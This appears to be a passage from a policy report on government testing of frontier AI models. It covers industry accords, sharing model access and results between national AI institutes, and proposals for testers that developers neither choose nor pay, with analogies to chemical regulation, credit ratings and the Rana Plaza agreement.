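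Trump defended the accord by saying that companies understand they have to "self-police", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). He also said that models are so complex that outsiders would find it very hard to examine them. UK AISI and METR do examine them, so the models' complexity is a better reason to fund skilled testers than to go without them. Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

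In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the framework "in many ways a positive step" that still left questions unanswered. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that it was "a start". The text gives some support to that defence, since the signers agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which could include a shared definition of an independent auditor. They also accepted that it may later make sense to turn the accord's steps into law.

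Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the accord to Trump and then drafted it (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Meta had refused to sign the EU code and has no announced agreement with CAISI. Microsoft has an agreement with CAISI and attended the White House meeting, but neither it nor Amazon signed the accord. Whether a company signs a common text is therefore a poor guide to whether it gives government testers access to its models. Reluctant companies may join only when the terms require little of them or when they write the terms themselves.

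Britain's newer joint text is the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed in early December. The Ditchley Foundation, a British conference organisation, drafted them after the King's meeting with developers. The signatories promise AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles bind anyone. UK AISI could cite the transparency promise to a reluctant developer, but the promise does not specify how many days testers would get or which version of a model they would test.

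### Sharing access and results between governments

Governments could also reduce their reliance on any one developer by pooling what they learn. On 1 April 2024 the British and American governments signed a memorandum of understanding on AI testing. Their institutes would work towards common methods, share information about models' abilities and risks, and consider exchanging staff. They also planned at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, which would not require a developer to grant early access.

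The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year went further because those models were unreleased. The two institutes ran separate, complementary tests. The developers agreed to let both take part, so neither institute had to pass its access to the other.

In November 2024 the institutes formed an international network with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. Members could compare methods on it without asking any company for access, but they learned nothing about how to share a closed model.

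An institute almost certainly can't pass its access to another institute without the developer's agreement. It usually has accounts on the developer's servers, which named staff use under confidentiality terms. American law can also hinder sharing, as the export directive of June 2026 did.

Test results are easier to share than access to the model, since an institute can describe a dangerous ability without exposing the model itself. Confidentiality terms may still forbid sharing the results, and the public doesn't know what the institutes' agreements allow. Classified findings are harder to share, because allied intelligence agencies normally let the country that produced a secret decide who else may see it.

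Shared results would have been useful in September 2026, when Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American testers but withheld it from UK AISI. British officials would have known something about the model before its launch, although they would have relied more on the US government as they relied less on Anthropic. They would have learned only about the risks the Americans had chosen to test, which might not have included loss of control, and UK AISI could not have followed up a strange result with its own test.

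Chemical regulators solved a similar problem in 1981. Members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, agreed to accept safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories followed agreed test methods and standards of good practice. A manufacturer can therefore test a chemical once and use the results in many countries. Developers might welcome the same arrangement for AI, since one long test would delay a launch less than several short ones in sequence. The arrangement would also make retaliation less effective, because a developer that shut out one institute would still face the others, which would share their findings.

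But chemists had standard tests to agree on, and national inspectors check the laboratories, while AI institutes are still inventing their methods. If one institute softened a report and the others relied on it, the report would mislead them all.

### Testers that developers neither choose nor pay

Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises the testing scheme under Executive Order 14409 because the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centres as assessors. These are research organisations, often run by universities or non-profit companies, that work for government agencies under long-term contracts. Candidates include MIT Lincoln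 Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

The centres' contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers for money and have no stake in whether a particular model is covered. They already have secure buildings and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that another assessor would add cost and time, and the order limits reviews to 30 days.

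The centres would be separate from developers but not from the government, since they would answer to the Defense Department, which is fighting Anthropic in court. A centre that wants its contract renewed could feel pressure to be harsh on one company and gentle with another. Developers could still decline to take part, because the order's scheme is voluntary.

Under pooled funding, developers would pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to their revenue, and the fund would pay testers a fixed fee. Taxpayers already fund UK AISI and CAISI, so a pool would matter mainly for private testers such as the auditors in the White House accord. Testers would also be assigned at random, so that they couldn't win more work by pleasing a client.

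American lawmakers came close to adopting such a system for credit ratings after the financial crisis of 2008. Banks had chosen and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later failed. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Senator Al Franken to have a board assign the agencies. The final law required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put it into effect. One objection was that an agency with guaranteed work has less reason to do it well. An accuracy bonus like the one in Gujarat could address that objection, but a second team would have to repeat some tests of each AI model to check the first team's accuracy.

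Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of qualified testers. If only four organisations could test a frontier model, each would be assigned about one in four of a developer's releases and would still have reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

An assigned tester can learn little if the developer gives it only an ordinary account for two days. Minimum access standards would specify what every tester gets, such as 20 business days, a version of the model with reduced safeguards, the reasoning traces and an engineer to answer questions. Publication by default would mean releasing the tester's summary on a fixed date unless someone outside the testing body accepted a written reason to withhold it. Developers would have less cause to resent a critical report if reports on every company's models came out on the same schedule.

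| Proposal | Problem it solves | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Federal research centres as assessors | Testers no longer need developers' money | Testers depend on the Defense Department, and developers can still refuse |
| Pooled funding | No developer can reward or punish a tester through its fee | Developers could cut the whole fund |
| Random assignment | Developers can't shop for a lenient tester | Few organisations are qualified, and they meet the same companies again |
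| Minimum access standards | Developers can't punish testers by quietly shortening tests | Someone must act when a developer falls short |
| Publication by default | Silence is no longer the easy choice | Testers can still choose gentle tests or mild wording |

None of these proposals would compel a developer to hand over a model. A contract that a court or arbitrator could enforce could do so without a new law, if developers signed it. Clothing companies signed such a contract with trade unions after the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in April 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people. More than 200 brands eventually joined the agreement, which was voluntary to sign but legally binding afterwards. The brands paid for it in proportion to how much they bought from Bangladesh. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published their reports. The unions could take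 a brand to arbitration, and they did so twice. Both brands settled.

The brands, however, agreed to inspections of their suppliers, whereas AI developers would be agreeing to inspections of themselves. The brands also signed under intense public pressure after a disaster. The six companies in the White House accord have already promised to meet regularly and set standards, so they could write such a contract as part of that work. Signing would be voluntary, though, and a company that expects bad results has the most reason to stay out.
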